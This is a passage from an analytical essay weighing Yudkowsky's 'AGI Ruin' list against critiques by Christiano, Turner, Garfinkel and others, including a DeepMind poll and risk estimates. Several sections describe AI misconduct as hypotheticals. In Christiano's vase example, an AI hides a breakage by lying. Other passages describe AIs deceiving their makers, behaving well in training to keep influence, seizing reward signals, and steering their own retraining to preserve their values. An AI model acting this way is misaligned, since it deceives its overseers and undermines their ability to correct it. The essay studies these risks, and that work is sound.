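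More than a dozen readers posted entries. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit described his as an unpolished brainstorm, written in about 40 minutes. It had fifteen points, two of which he marked as already mentioned, under headings such as "Traps" and "Oversight". He suggested giving the AI a small penalty for every step of reasoning, with the penalty rising steeply as it thought more. He also suggested using parts of the environment unrelated to the task as hidden tripwires, with a large penalty if the AI disturbed them.

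One reply called Kulveit's list the best so far and "what to beat", but readers also pointed out flaws in it. In his third point, Kulveit proposed an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, and whose simplest way to do that is to complete its task. Another reader objected that a powerful AI with this goal might destroy its makers, or the world, to ensure that nobody could ever rebuild it.

Kulveit thought a capable writer using GPT-3 could expand his points to about ten times their length, in a compelling style, in a few hours to a few days, but he saw no sense in doing it himself. He was happy to agree that Yudkowsky was better than anyone else at writing fiction about alignment, but he had understood the claim to be that nobody else could invent the principles. In August 2023 another writer turned Kulveit's list into an explanatory essay and reported spending about three hours on it.

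Other entrants said they spent between half an hour and about three hours on their entries. Lauro Langosco wrote his entry before reading any others and said most of his points were obviously unoriginal. He proposed that the AI should settle for a plan that was very likely to work instead of maximising its chance of success, and should stop and notify people if its instructions were unclear. A self-described total amateur spent an hour on a list and advised anyone who could not do significantly better to think hard before working on AI. Many entries shared ideas, including limits on planning, small side effects and plans that people can understand. One commenter suspected that the contest had missed the strongest candidates, because people who can do this tend to be busy and had very little notice.

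Christiano replied but did not submit a list. He thought a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for designing such a system and predicted that the outcome would "come down to a question of taste". He saw the claim about the original list in much the same way.

Christiano instead offered an argument for why corrigibility might be a natural category. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning your house. You would rate it well for telling you, lower for quietly clearing up, and lower still for a clumsy attempt to hide the evidence. But you would rate it highest if it replaced the vase and lied so well that you never noticed. Honesty and successful deception therefore both score well, while the behaviour between them scores badly. Christiano thought that because of this gap, the line between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour was not just arbitrary. One reader wrote that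 the argument gave them a better intuition for the idea than anything they had read before, though it would have earned no credit in a contest for the best list.

When Yudkowsky published his version, one reader compared it with the attempts by Kulveit and John Wentworth, another entrant. The reader saw no clear winner and thought the differences were mostly a matter of taste, apart from a couple of items that one list or another had missed. The reader also found Yudkowsky's principles much less clearly fundamental than the items in *AGI Ruin*. This was one person's quick estimate, and Yudkowsky had not set up any judging. It fits Christiano's prediction but doesn't establish that the lists were equally good.

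### Silence, contests and earlier publications as evidence

Nobody else published a comparable list before June 2022, but how strongly this suggests that nobody else could have written one depends on how likely a capable person was to publish it. Suppose that *n* people could have written such a list, and that each independently had a probability *q* of publishing one unprompted during the five years Yudkowsky mentions. The chance that none of them did is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With ten such people and *q* at 5 percent, that chance is about 60 percent, so the absence of a list would be unsurprising. With *q* at 50 percent, it is about 0.1 percent, and the absence would be strong evidence that there were not ten such people.

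Yudkowsky's inference therefore depends on *q* being high, but his own case is evidence against that. He could presumably have written the list at any time in those five years, and he tried several times to write an organised version, but he didn't publish one until June 2022. Others also had a reason to leave the job to him, since they would expect the best-known pessimist in the field to explain his own pessimism.

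The corrigibility challenge could not test item 41 as Yudkowsky wrote it, because anyone who enters a contest has been prompted. It could test the weaker claim that nobody else can produce material of similar quality, and what Kulveit wrote in 40 minutes is evidence against that claim. The evidence is limited because the topic was narrower than the original list's, and an afternoon's work is easier to match than a summary of the whole problem.

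Earlier publications are better evidence, because their authors had no list to imitate. Hubinger's citations and the ELK report show that other people had found many of the same difficulties, and some that Yudkowsky left out. They don't show that any one of these people had all of the ideas, or would have had them without Yudkowsky. Two of the four authors Hubinger named worked at MIRI, and the other two had debated Yudkowsky at length. But requiring complete independence from Yudkowsky would exclude nearly everyone, however able, in a field he helped to found.

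Disagreement with the list is another reason someone might not have written it. Writing it sincerely required believing that the difficulties add up to near-certain extinction, and Christiano, who knew most of them well, did not believe that. Yudkowsky's standard would wrongly count someone like him as unable to write the list. A fairer test would have been to ask several researchers, before June 2022, to write down the main difficulties independently, and then to have outsiders judge the lists without knowing who wrote which.

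## Did other researchers share its certainty?

Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's case but thought people would probably keep control of their future. In the comments under his reply to the list, he put the risk of losing that control to AI at about 20 percent, and the risk of extinction slightly lower. A reader who had expected anything between 30 and 90 percent thanked him for giving a number.

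In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction at "roughly 1". If that means 99 percent, it is 8.6 bits away from the 20 percent estimate on the log-odds scale he had used in April. Moving from 20 percent to 99 percent would require evidence about 400 times as likely in a world where humanity goes extinct as in one where it survives.

Yudkowsky assumes that developers build AGI with something like present methods, while Christiano's figure has no such condition, so the two men were not estimating quite the same thing. But this difference can't explain most of the gap between their estimates. Even if Christiano had thought there was only a 50 percent chance that developers would use such methods, and no risk if they didn't, his figure for Yudkowsky's case would have been only 40 percent.

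### Nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements

Christiano posted *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* on 19 June 2022. He began with 19 points of agreement, partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. He believed that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He did not expect a warning clear enough to convince everyone beforehand. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID made him less confident.

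He also agreed with some of the main technical claims in Section B. He wrote that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal might behave well in training to keep its influence.

Most of Christiano's 27 disagreements are about how much follows from this. Yudkowsky's main evidence that training fails to instil goals is natural selection, but Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thought that with careful breeders, the process might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

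Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. He agreed that the problem looked hard and said he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made his claims with moderate confidence. He used the word "overconfident" in five of the 27 points. In his summary, he said Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and made fairly clear arguments, but also made confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

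Christiano thought the outcome was uncertain, though he was not confident that things would go well. He argued that society had put so little effort into alignment that nobody yet knew how hard it was, and that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was weak evidence that none existed. He also pointed out that people have several separate hopes for solving alignment, all of which would have to fail for doom to be nearly certain. He thought much of the chance of survival came from the possibility that the problem would turn out to be easier than the one he was preparing for.

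Christiano stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so a reader who trusted neither man would have to look elsewhere for reasons. A mathematics graduate student who had privately listed objections to Yudkowsky's post found that eleven of them were also on Christiano's list. In a later review under Christiano's post, another reader judged that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano where the two men disagreed. This is one person's impression, but the DeepMind poll described below is consistent with it.

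### What the first critical try implies

Christiano's first disagreement is about the "first critical try". He said Yudkowsky often slides between two claims:

- Developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try.
- Developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but disagreed that researchers can't learn how to do it beforehand. He said they already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions to answer. They could learn from all of these while mistakes were still survivable.

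He thought the real difficulty was that nothing forces developers to use what they learn. A company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, and it isn't clear which small experiments resemble the dangerous case. So he thought the need to succeed on the first try made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

In item 13, the item most relevant here, Yudkowsky writes that many problems will not "naturally" appear in weaker AIs, but allows that researchers could foresee some of them and produce them deliberately. He therefore does not make the second claim there. He thinks people can learn something beforehand, but probably too little.

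Yudkowsky's example of a problem that appears late is an AI that deceives its makers, but critics thought researchers could study this early. In *On AGI Ruin*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people deceive each other, and so do dogs and cats, so it should be easy to make the problem appear in a system too weak to be dangerous. Christiano argued that deception's ability to hide other problems adds little to the overall risk, because if researchers fail to solve deception, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can go on to study those problems.

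Yudkowsky still has a good reply in item 14, where he argues that an AI may behave differently once it has a real chance of killing and replacing its programmers. A laboratory can imitate that chance, but nobody knows how good the imitation has to be. This is a serious reason to worry about the first critical try. However, it supports a probability near 1 only if the laboratory results are almost worthless, and neither side had shown that they were.

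### The DeepMind poll

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each item on Yudkowsky's list in the summer of 2022. Victoria Krakovna, who ran the poll, published the results on 12 August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The ratings ran from "agree" to "disagree", with "unclear" in the middle, and respondents could add comments. Their answers were anonymous and the team sorted the ratings within each item, so readers can't follow one person's views through the list.

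The team reported the most agreement on nine items, most of them about what powerful AI would be like. Respondents largely agreed that AI will not stop at human ability (item 1), that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over (item 2) and that training a system on a goal does not reliably give it that goal (item 16). They also largely agreed that pursuing a goal conflicts with accepting correction (item 23), although some thought developers could avoid building AIs that pursue goals so single-mindedly.

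There was most disagreement with four items:

- **Item 6, that someone must perform a pivotal act.** The team agreed that the period of acute risk has to end, but not that a small group has to end it with one unilateral action.
- **Item 24, that people confuse two different approaches to alignment.** These are building an AI that people can correct, and building one that acts on its own judgement of what humanity would want. Respondents hardly ever saw this confusion, and thought the difficulties of the first approach might be surmountable.
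- **Item 39, on noticing lethal difficulties unaided.** Most of them did not think researchers had to generate all the arguments themselves to make progress.
- **Item 42, that there is no plan.** They doubted that a surviving world would need the kind of plan they took Yudkowsky to have in mind.

Another 16 items, more than a third of the list, divided the team. They include item 4, that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI; item 7, on pivotal weak acts; and item 21, which contains what Yudkowsky calls "the central result". He argues there that once an AI's abilities start to carry over to new situations, they will carry over further than its alignment does. One respondent mostly agreed but drew some hope from the fact that people can carry their values into new situations.

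Respondents often accepted an item as worded but not what Yudkowsky seemed to conclude from it. In item 26, he says that knowing a medium-strength AI is planning to kill us does not let us build a stronger one that isn't. All four people who commented mostly agreed, but one added that such a discovery would "*massively* change the position we are in", because governments and laboratories would react. Two others mostly agreed with item 3 but called it misleading, citing Christiano's point about the first critical try. The team later wished it had asked respondents to rate each statement and its implications for the risk separately.

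This makes the poll hard to use as a measure of certainty, and it did not ask for an overall probability. It also had only eight respondents. If six of eight agree with an item, a standard 95 percent interval for the share of all such researchers who agree runs from about 41 to 93 percent, and that assumes a random sample. These respondents were colleagues at one company, some of them rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own wording, and at least two had Christiano's reply in mind. The poll is better evidence that informed people could accept many of the items without accepting the strategy or the tone.

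In a later review of the post, Krakovna wrote that she expected the pattern to hold for the current team, perhaps with somewhat more disagreement, but she had not repeated the poll. She had hoped other groups would run their own versions, but as far as she could tell, none had.

### Agreeing with most of it

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky more than Christiano did. He does not work in AI safety and warned readers that he lacked technical knowledge, but he tried to reconstruct the view of the world behind the items and reduced it to ten claims:

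| Claim | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|
| 1. A powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone, and there is no second chance | Agrees |
| 2. Every known pivotal act requires a powerful AGI | Mostly agrees |
| 3. Without a pivotal act, AGI arrives roughly on schedule, and five more groups can build it within two years of the first | Least convinced |
| 4. Safety methods that work on weak AGIs fail on powerful ones | Agrees |
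| 5. Most safety ideas and most safety work are useless for making a powerful AGI safe | Agrees |
| 6. Nobody has a useful plan, and only Yudkowsky seems to understand the problems well enough to explain them | Mostly agrees |
| 7. Most attempts at safety research end up making AI more capable | Agrees |
| 8. Nobody knows what is going on inside these systems, and training against what we observe there would make the observations unreliable | Mostly agrees |
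| 9. People could solve the problem with enough time and repeated attempts, but will get neither | Agrees |
| 10. Therefore, doom | Agrees that it follows from the other nine |

The seventh claim is his own addition, which he thought followed from the list and was central to it.

His doubts about the third claim, from item 4, concern how knowledge spreads. He thought the leading group might have an insight that nobody else finds or steals, or might be much more competent than the sixth-best group. He gave the example of inventors who try to tell everyone about a discovery but are ignored for years. A longer lead would give the first group more time to make its system safe.

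He wrote that even if all his more optimistic doubts proved right, the probability of doom would still be far too high, and mostly the same things would need doing. But his doubts matter for the estimate, because he thought the combination of a single attempt and very little time made the problem nearly impossible.

Alex Lawsen, who is not an alignment researcher either, described the same gap from a reader's side. In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, Lawsen (2022) reacted briefly to items 1 to 36. He was so often more than 50 percent sure of a claim but far from certain that he used an abbreviation for "above 50, lower confidence". He applied it to five items, including the ones on the first critical try and on corrigibility. He complained that in such cases people kept giving him reasons to be above 50, and none made him more confident. He imagined Yudkowsky replying that a smarter reader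 would find the arguments sufficient.

That complaint about the list is fair. Several good reasons to expect an AI to have the wrong goals may all leave open the same possibility, such as developers noticing the problem in time and correcting it. Adding more reasons of the same type does not rule that possibility out. To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky would need arguments against the particular ways the first reasons could fail.

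Other sympathetic readers also expressed some doubt. One long-standing pessimist put the chance of a good outcome at 10 to 30 percent. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowky's AGI Ruin*, called the path to AGI extremely dangerous but added that he might be wrong, because intelligence could be a harder problem than recent progress suggested.

### Turner's objection to the questions

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, said in his review of the list that many of Yudkowsky's questions were themselves unreasonable, because no good evidence or argument had singled them out as worth asking. He therefore thought "overconfident" was the wrong criticism, since an overconfident person gives extreme answers to reasonable questions. If he is right, lowering the probabilities from 99 percent to 60 would not help.

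Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, uses the loss function as his main example. This is the formula that scores an AI's outputs during training. Yudkowsky and many others discuss whether a loss function captures what people want. Turner replied in January 2023 that a loss function determines how training changes the numbers inside the network, and so which habits of thought the network acquires, and that it isn't a goal. He compared this to teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give the dog a treat just for lifting its front paws. The treat helps teach the dog to stand, even though it rewards something other than the trainer's final aim.

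This bears on items 18 and 19, where Yudkowsky argues that no signal an AI receives through its sensors reliably shows whether it has done what people wanted. He says an AI that strongly optimised such a signal would take control of it and kill anyone who might interfere. Turner agreed that an AI which mainly valued its own reward would be a disaster. But he did not think developers needed a reward that was safe to maximise, because they could use rewards to produce an AI that valued something else.

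Turner also rejected item 16's use of evolution as its main evidence. He thought AI training was more like the way each person's values develop from the brain's reward system, because both work by many small adjustments within one learner. People's values have also developed this way billions of times, whereas Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the only known case. Turner accepted that brains and AI systems differ, but argued that evolution differs from AI training even more in nearly every respect.

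For item 21, Turner gave the example of an AI that comes to care about bananas early in training. If it still cares about them as its abilities grow, it has a reason to steer its further training so that later versions do too, since otherwise there would be fewer bananas. Its values might then carry over along with its abilities. Turner called this argument reasonably strong but not airtight.

Turner's criticism changes the problem but does not remove it. He agreed that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI reliably acquire values compatible with human ones, and his central worry was that training might instil the wrong ones. In the banana example, someone still has to get the AI to care about bananas rather than fruit in general before it can protect its values. Yudkowsky could restate much of his case in these terms, but he would then have to argue about which values a given kind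 of training produces. Turner thought that evidence from people and from experiments on neural networks bore on that question more directly than evolution did.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten set several people's estimates of the risk side by side, in *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* (2023):

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
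| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working on AI alignment | about 30% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50%, on a somewhat different question |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | apparently over 90% |

The named people are well known rather than randomly sampled, and they did not all answer the same question. The two group figures are also biased in opposite directions, because worried people are more likely to go into alignment and many machine learning researchers have never studied the subject. Even so, the average alignment worker's view was much closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's.

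Experts still disagreed strongly in 2025. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), a talk he gave that April, examined why. He thought the fundamental danger lay more in the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, than in the possibility that an AI would escape control. Someone who shares his view could think the total risk is high and still reject much of Yudkowsky's list, so a person's probability estimate is a poor guide to which arguments they accept.

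Rohin Shah, who took part in the 2021 chats with Yudkowsky and now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that catastrophe is the default. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" for it, only many arguments that made it plausible, and that this was enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. Wiblin introduced this as a minority view and said most people in AI safety expect AI to acquire disastrously wrong goals unless a huge effort prevents it. People who believe that could still expect the effort to succeed, and so put the risk well below Yudkowsky's estimate.

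These are individual opinions, so they can't show whether the average estimate has risen or fallen since 2023. But people now use the word "doomer" for views much less certain than Yudkowsky's. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, an EA Forum post about a live debate, the podcaster Liron Shapira calls himself a doomer and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50 percent.

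For the debate, Shapira had set out eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence. Anyone who rejects doom has to accept at least one of them. If you reject each claim with 85 percent confidence, given that the earlier ones are false, the probability of doom is about 17 percent (0.85¹¹). At 94 percent confidence, it is about 51 percent. To reach 99 percent, you would have to reject each claim with about 99.9 percent confidence.

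## Does the author's record justify deferring to him?

Hardly anyone could reach Yudkowsky's estimate of 99 percent from the arguments in *AGI Ruin* alone, so a reader who adopts it is probably deferring to him in part. Accepting a conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the argument, is often sensible. Someone with ten hours to spend on nanotechnology will learn more by finding out what specialists believe than by starting to study the chemistry.

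In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) acknowledged that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has often warned against it. But he thought that many people, especially newcomers, deferred to Yudkowsky anyway. He cited the strong reaction to "Death With Dignity", which contained few new arguments, as evidence. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the chat logs just before it. Another commenter doubted that many readers had finished them.

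### Can an expert be right without being able to explain why?

In the comments under Christiano's reply to the list, Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, suggested that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he would have found them easier to explain. Another user asked why an expert could not have correct intuitions that he was unable to explain fully. The user wrote that outsiders who don't trust the expert may fairly demand an explanation, but that the expert's own confidence should depend on whether he is right, not on whether he can persuade others.

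Experts can recognize that something is true before they can explain why. A chess master, for example, can see at a glance that a position is lost and still need ten minutes to show it. *Limits to legibility*, an EA Forum essay, compares mastery of a field to a well-trained neural network whose workings are opaque even to its owner. It adds that one mental process may reach conclusions while another produces justifications for them. An expert pressed for reasons might therefore offer a plausible argument that has little to do with why he believes the conclusion. If this is true of Yudkowsky, he could reasonably keep his conclusion even after someone refuted an item on his list.

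But the network has to be well trained. The chess master has lost thousands of games, whereas nobody has yet watched an AI far beyond human ability succeed or fail, so Yudkowsky must have trained his intuitions on something else.

Ngo agreed that how far to trust such intuitions was a judgement call. In their debate he had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions instead of "postdictions", or explanations of things that have already happened. Yudkowsky seemed confused that Ngo cared about the difference, which made Ngo trust his intuitions less. Ngo allowed that Yudkowsky might have detailed ideas about intelligence that he was unwilling to publish, but thought it was then up to Yudkowsky to say so. Another participant accepted that intuition could justify high confidence without a clear explanation, but expected it to produce predictions about something, which could include the many small, unspoken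 ones people make whenever they build something that works.

### Christiano's demand for forecasts

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano turned this into an argument about what readers should accept as evidence. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Yudkowsky would like to say that the last twenty years have given him a lot of evidence for his intuitions and his way of thinking.
2. If so, he should be able to make forecasts that are systematically better than those of people who think differently.
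3. If he can't offer any, readers should doubt that his intuitions have so much evidence behind them, or at least want to know why it produces no forecasts.
4. Without forecasts, the case depends on the written arguments, and he should defend those against serious objections.

Christiano offered to make predictions on any questions Yudkowsky considered a fair test, or to supply random questions himself. He expected to do slightly better than Yudkowsky.

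He also considered the possibility that Yudkowsky had developed his intuitions by working through many arguments rather than by watching events. A mathematician may develop an excellent feel for which theorems are true just by writing proofs for years. But if two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it by the ordinary rules of proof. So disagreements over this kind of intuition also have to be settled by the written arguments.

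The second step is the weakest. An engineer may know that a bridge will collapse under its full load and still be no better than other people at forecasting next year's traffic. Christiano's argument also depends on Yudkowsky's view implying something testable before the disaster, and whether it does is a separate dispute.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already had this quarrel in November 2021, when they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best system. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view that AI improves without giant jumps wherever many people are working on it. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well.

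Christiano was not shocked by another fourfold gain on this test, because he guessed that progress had been about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, and few people had been working on it. He said Yudkowsky could not win much by citing isolated events to which Christiano would have given a 10 percent chance. To gain from them, he said, Yudkowsky would have to give such events higher odds beforehand without losing too much the other 90 percent of the time, when progress is boring. He offered to state their rival predictions in advance. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano spent too little time naming concrete possibilities and saying whether they fitted his view.

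Christiano cited two of Yudkowsky's forecasts in his reply, and both were wrong. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, whose discovery CERN announced in 2012. He had also said in many places that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano chose these forecasts because they concern how science works, which Yudkowsky makes confident claims about in the list. Two forecasts are a small sample, but in both Yudkowsky underrated what a large, well-funded field could do. He makes a similar judgement about the AI safety field in Section C.

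A reviewer of Christiano's post later divided the disagreement into three parts: how suddenly AI will advance, whether something like present methods can align it, and a "metadebate" over what kinds of argument people should listen to. The reviewer leaned towards Yudkowsky on the technical questions but sympathised with Christiano on the metadebate, and called the Higgs forecast incredibly biased.

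The same reviewer thought Christiano had failed to answer one of Yudkowsky's better points, that if engineers have overlooked something important in a rocket's design, the oversight is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. When the target is narrow, ignorance lowers the chance of hitting it. Readers can accept this argument without trusting Yudkowsky's intuition. It is a reason to worry more, but how much more depends on how narrow the target is, which is what the two men disagree about.

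### Garfinkel's six cases

Garfinkel published his essay on the same day as Christiano's reply. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. His own estimate for this century was in the low to middle single digits. He supported the argument with six cases from Yudkowsky's past:

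| Case | What Yudkowsky held or did | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, up to at least 1999 | Guessed that it would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause extinction by default | It did not arrive |
| His own AI project, 2001 | Expected his team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not, and little of the technical work proved useful |
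| Debate with the economist Robin Hanson, 2008 | Expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that soon took over | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Arguments for AI risk, early 2010s | Wrote as if they were close to decisive, and recalls putting doom at around 50 percent | They relied on a very sudden advance and had important gaps |
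| "Coherence arguments", mid-2010s | Used theorems about rational choice as a foundation of the case for AI risk | Later critics found that they imply little about how AIs will behave |
| Admitting mistakes | Wrote at length about his early errors | He discussed why he had neglected alignment, and not these forecasts |

Garfinkel considered only the first two cases fairly clear-cut. In the third, he was struck by the size of the jump Yudkowsky was willing to defend. Hanson had asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right except for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some years to reach a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and more after it. Garfinkel thought even this reduced claim needed much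 stronger support than facts such as the small size of the human genome.

### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the most detailed defence. Yudkowsky was about 17 when he wrote most of the nanotechnology text and about 20 when he last revised it. Habryka compared bringing it up to digging up somebody's school essays, and listed some foolish opinions he himself had held at that age. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had labelled his 2001 forecast "only a guess". Bensinger added that Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology was about as wrong as that of Drexler, the leading authority.

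Garfinkel later rejected the comparison with school essays, because very few young people conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to the current one. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky's behaviour was unusual but thought it spoke well of him, since it is worse to hold an alarming belief and do nothing about it. This is a defence of Yudkowsky's character, but it doesn't make his forecast any better.

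Habryka's other main complaint was about how the cases were selected. He was confident he could write a more damaging essay of this type about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel himself had called the cases cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would surely look better. Another commenter imagined an investigator who compiles the bad deeds of Alice, who has a reputation for great virtue. A reader who had expected a longer list should end up thinking better of her.

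Suppose a search like Garfinkel's would find six such cases in every poor forecaster's record. If it would also find six in 90 percent of good forecasters' records, finding them in Yudkowsky's multiplies the odds that he is a poor forecaster by only 1.1. If it would find six in 30 percent of good forecasters' records, the multiplier is 3.3. Nobody has run the same search on anyone else, so we don't know which percentage is closer to the truth.

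Garfinkel later explained that he had picked the first examples that came to mind from old papers and mailing lists he had read some years earlier. He had meant to present them as the beliefs that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but decided he could not defend that claim. He now thought his conclusion about deference needed more support, and that he might drop the fifth case. He still believed Yudkowsky had a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Habryka answered that the only two clear examples came from the same very early period.

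Garfinkel mentioned only briefly that Yudkowsky had done more than almost anyone to develop the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, but several critics thought this deserved far more weight. Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who do pioneering work, since cautious people avoid big mistakes by making no big claims. Branwen recalled that even on a fringe mailing list Yudkowsky once used, many people assumed that any AI would automatically be friendly. Another commenter compared him to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before his colleagues but also predicted that the Nazis would win the war.

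Garfinkel answered that someone can be early without being well calibrated, which means giving probabilities that match how often things happen. Suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 percent. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates towards that figure, though they stayed well below it. Even so, 50 percent may have been much too high for the evidence available in 2020.

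Early insights also came from people other than Yudkowsky. One commenter found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, replied with an early version of the orthogonality thesis, saying that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motivation to act morally.

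The commenters also argued about quantum physics. In 2008 Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, an obvious fact. Christiano broadly agreed and thought 99 percent was a defensible estimate. But he objected that Yudkowsky had compared it to the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, which people could still be sure of if current physics turned out to be completely wrong. Here a well-informed critic shares Yudkowsky's conclusion but thinks he is too sure of it. The example doesn't count as a failed forecast, because no experiment has settled the matter.

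### Forecasts that have come due

By 2026, enough time had passed to judge some of Yudkowsky's older forecasts. On the whole, he was better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how people would build it.

His forecast about small groups has failed so far. The strongest AI systems of 2026 come from large companies, which train them with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Even Bensinger, in his reply to Garfinkel, conceded that Yudkowsky had not foreseen the success of deep learning, the method that produced these systems by training large neural networks on data. Bensinger thought that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had done better. He also thought Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AGI was likely to need and overestimated the importance of AIs improving themselves.

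Christiano's alternative has held up better. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he predicted that any AI capable of transforming the world would come from mainstream work and have more effort behind it than language models had at the time. The leading systems of 2026 descend from those language models, and companies have since invested far more in them. Yudkowsky had thought the decisive advance might come from an area few people were working on. That has not happened so far, though it still could.

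Hanson's views in the 2008 debate have not held up especially well either. He praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Branwen judged that Yudkowsky had won the debate, because simple, general programs with much more computing power had replaced the specialised methods Hanson favoured. Garfinkel thought Hanson had been closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and data. Both can be right, since they are judging different parts of the debate.

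Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human ability, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. Both dates were too early. But one of Garfinkel's commenters observed that almost everyone else in 1999 would have called the idea of AGI ridiculous or expected it much later. AI's progress since then has strengthened that defence. His forecasts are also not always too early. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky predicted a later date than Carl Shulman did for computers to master Go.

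He was also right about protein folding, which AlphaFold 2 largely managed while being nothing like a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also both forecast whether an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Around the time of their 2021 discussions, Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. Because Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had, the result is about one bit of evidence in his favor, while their estimates of the extinction risk differ by about 8.6 bits. A forecast about a mathematics contest also provides little evidence about extinction.

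### How much weight his view should get

Ngo and Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but disagreed about how much to defer to him. Garfinkel wanted readers to trust Yudkowsky's estimates no more than those of other established researchers. Ngo thought readers should correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view a good deal of weight, because few people have a coherent picture of the whole problem. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities on his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, the error would rarely change a grant decision.

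Rohin Shah disagreed, and gave the example of money spent on preventing engineered pandemics from destroying humanity. Such work matters in the long run only if AI does not kill everyone first. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 99.99 percent should therefore divide the value of the work by 10,000, while someone who puts it at 50 percent should divide it by 2, so their valuations differ by a factor of 5,000. Shah had the 99.99 percent figure for Yudkowsky's view secondhand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95 percent, which would still make the valuations differ by a factor of 10.

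Ngo answered that readers should work out what each person's whole view recommends and divide their resources among those recommendations, rather than take numbers from different people one question at a time. Yudkowsky's view would then get a share of the time spent training promising researchers, but it would not take all the money for pandemics. Shah replied that somebody still has to set the shares, and that lowering one from 50 to 30 percent moves a fifth of all the resources.

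Ngo's method is more useful to a funder dividing a budget than to someone who wants to know how likely extinction is. Yudkowsky saw the importance of the problem early, which is a good reason to read his arguments closely, but his forecasts give no reason to prefer his figure to the average estimate of other people who have studied the question. As one commenter advised, a person who defers to him could conclude that "we're probably doomed", but not that the chance is 99 percent.

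## Are the list's claims unfalsifiable?

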